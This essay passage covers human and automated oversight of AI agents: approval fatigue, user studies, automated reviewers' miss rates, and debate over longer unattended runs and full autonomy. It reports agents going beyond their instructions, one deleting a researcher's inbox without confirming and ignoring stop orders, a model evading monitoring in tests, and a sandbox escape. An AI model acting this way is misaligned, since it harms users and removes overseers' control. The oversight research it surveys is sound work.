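Short runs help only if the person who steps in pays attention. *Approval fatigue* is the tendency to approve frequent requests without reading them. Claude Code's users approve 93% of requests, but that doesn't by itself prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. OpenAI's automated reviewer assesses every request it receives and still approves about 99%.

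*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how people respond to requests they ought to question. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

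People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of the actions they hadn't requested. About a third of them let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet. In another group, an AI reviewer handled eight routine actions and sent the other ten to the person, including all seven unrequested ones. People in this group allowed 46% of the unrequested actions.

A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. When the assistant asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time. Some people joined this group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison with the other two groups is less reliable.

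The people who received the most requests approved the smallest share, the opposite of what we would expect if fatigue made people approve more. But the session took only about 11 minutes, perhaps too little time for fatigue to set in, and nobody's real money or files were at risk. The study is better evidence that people approve plausible extra actions even when they aren't tired. For example, 88% of the people asked to approve every action allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which seems helpful.

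Reports from real use give clearer evidence that users tire of approving requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched approvals off, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command without making its effect clear. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

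Asking a reviewer more often can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this by assuming that each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. In the model, a system that sends a person 500 requests a day can end up with worse results than one that sends five. This result doesn't come from an experiment on people, and the best number of requests would vary with the reviewer and the job.

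An agent can reduce repeated approval requests by asking about the whole job at once. Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* describes Claude Code's Plan Mode, in which the user reviews and edits a plan before the agent does anything. The user reads one plan carefully instead of clicking through dozens of requests, but can't approve in advance something that neither the user nor the agent foresees.

An employer can also test whether its reviewers are reading the requests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends inserting known mistakes among them and measuring how many the reviewers catch. If a reviewer has too many requests to read properly, the employer should slow the agents down or add staff.

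### Whether unattended runs should get longer

AI companies are trying to let agents work alone for longer. In August, Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026) summarised a Wired report that OpenAI was testing a mode in which Codex sets itself follow-up tasks and keeps working until the user puts it "to sleep". In November, Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) gave guidance to developers whose agents run indefinitely and decide when to act.

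Anthropic argues that agents can be left to run longer because training and safeguards make harmful acts rarer and a sandbox limits the damage. It says that people can supervise agents less closely when the limits are tight, and that excessive caution also has a downside because it gives up increasingly valuable work.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a typical 10,000 actions taken by Codex for OpenAI's own staff. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone. Auto-review, an automated reviewer, approved 713 of them and blocked seven. After being blocked, Codex found a safer method in four cases and stopped to ask a person in three.

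In tests with artificial examples, Auto-review blocked 90.3% of actions that went too far. If it did as well on the illustrative agent, the rate of harmful acts would fall from one in 10,000 steps to about one in 100,000, and the risk of at least one harmful act in a 3,000-step run would fall from 26% to about 3%. If the company then made its runs ten times longer, the risk per run would return to about 26%.

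The 90.3% may also be too optimistic for real use. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of real actions that went too far, but this figure is based on only 52 examples, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic says the system does not replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

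Longer runs also depend on someone being able to stop the agent. Yan cites a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox without confirming, and didn't stop when told to. A stop button therefore has to cut off the agent's access rather than send it another instruction. Automatic monitoring can help, but OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests that asked the model to evade monitoring.

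Other researchers would let measured reliability determine how long an agent runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends narrowing what an agent may do, or adding human review, when its performance gets worse. Zhou and colleagues propose using benchmark results to estimate each step's success rate, then updating the estimate as the agent works for a particular user. This approach has the advantage of basing longer runs on how well the agent does the job it will actually be given. General accuracy scores can't replace such measurements. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points, yet people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability target.

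Serious harm is rare, so measuring how often it happens takes a long time. To be 95% confident that an agent's rate of harmful acts is below one in 10,000 steps, a company would need about 30,000 steps without a harmful act, or about 94 runs of 318 steps. A new model or a redesigned website could make that record obsolete. Measured reliability is therefore a good guide to common mistakes, such as wrong entries in customer records, but not to rare, serious ones, such as wrong payments, because a company can't wait for enough of them to learn how often they happen.

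In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) oppose building fully autonomous agents, which they define as agents that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". They argue mainly that every increase in an agent's control adds risks to safety, security and privacy, and that individually safe actions can combine to cause unforeseen harm. They accept that greater autonomy can make agents more useful, but find no clear benefit in giving up human control completely.

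They point to a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems. OpenAI's sandbox escape in July 2026 further supports their argument.

Supporters of full autonomy reply that it could help people understand human intelligence or compensate for human error. Mitchell and colleagues answer that even a much more capable AI should leave people some control. A more practical objection is that keeping a person involved doesn't guarantee control. The people who caught the 1980 mistake could check independent evidence, but a user approving an agent's 50th request of the morning may see only the agent's description of the proposed action.

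Their proposal also permits more than its title may suggest. They favour semi-autonomous agents, which work within predefined constraints. An agent that writes scripts inside a VM arguably does so if its network rules are fixed and it can't change its own permissions, so their proposal would let it draft a report overnight. The hourly helper that Astra set up to fix software tests comes much closer to what they oppose, because it had every available permission and needed no approval for individual actions.
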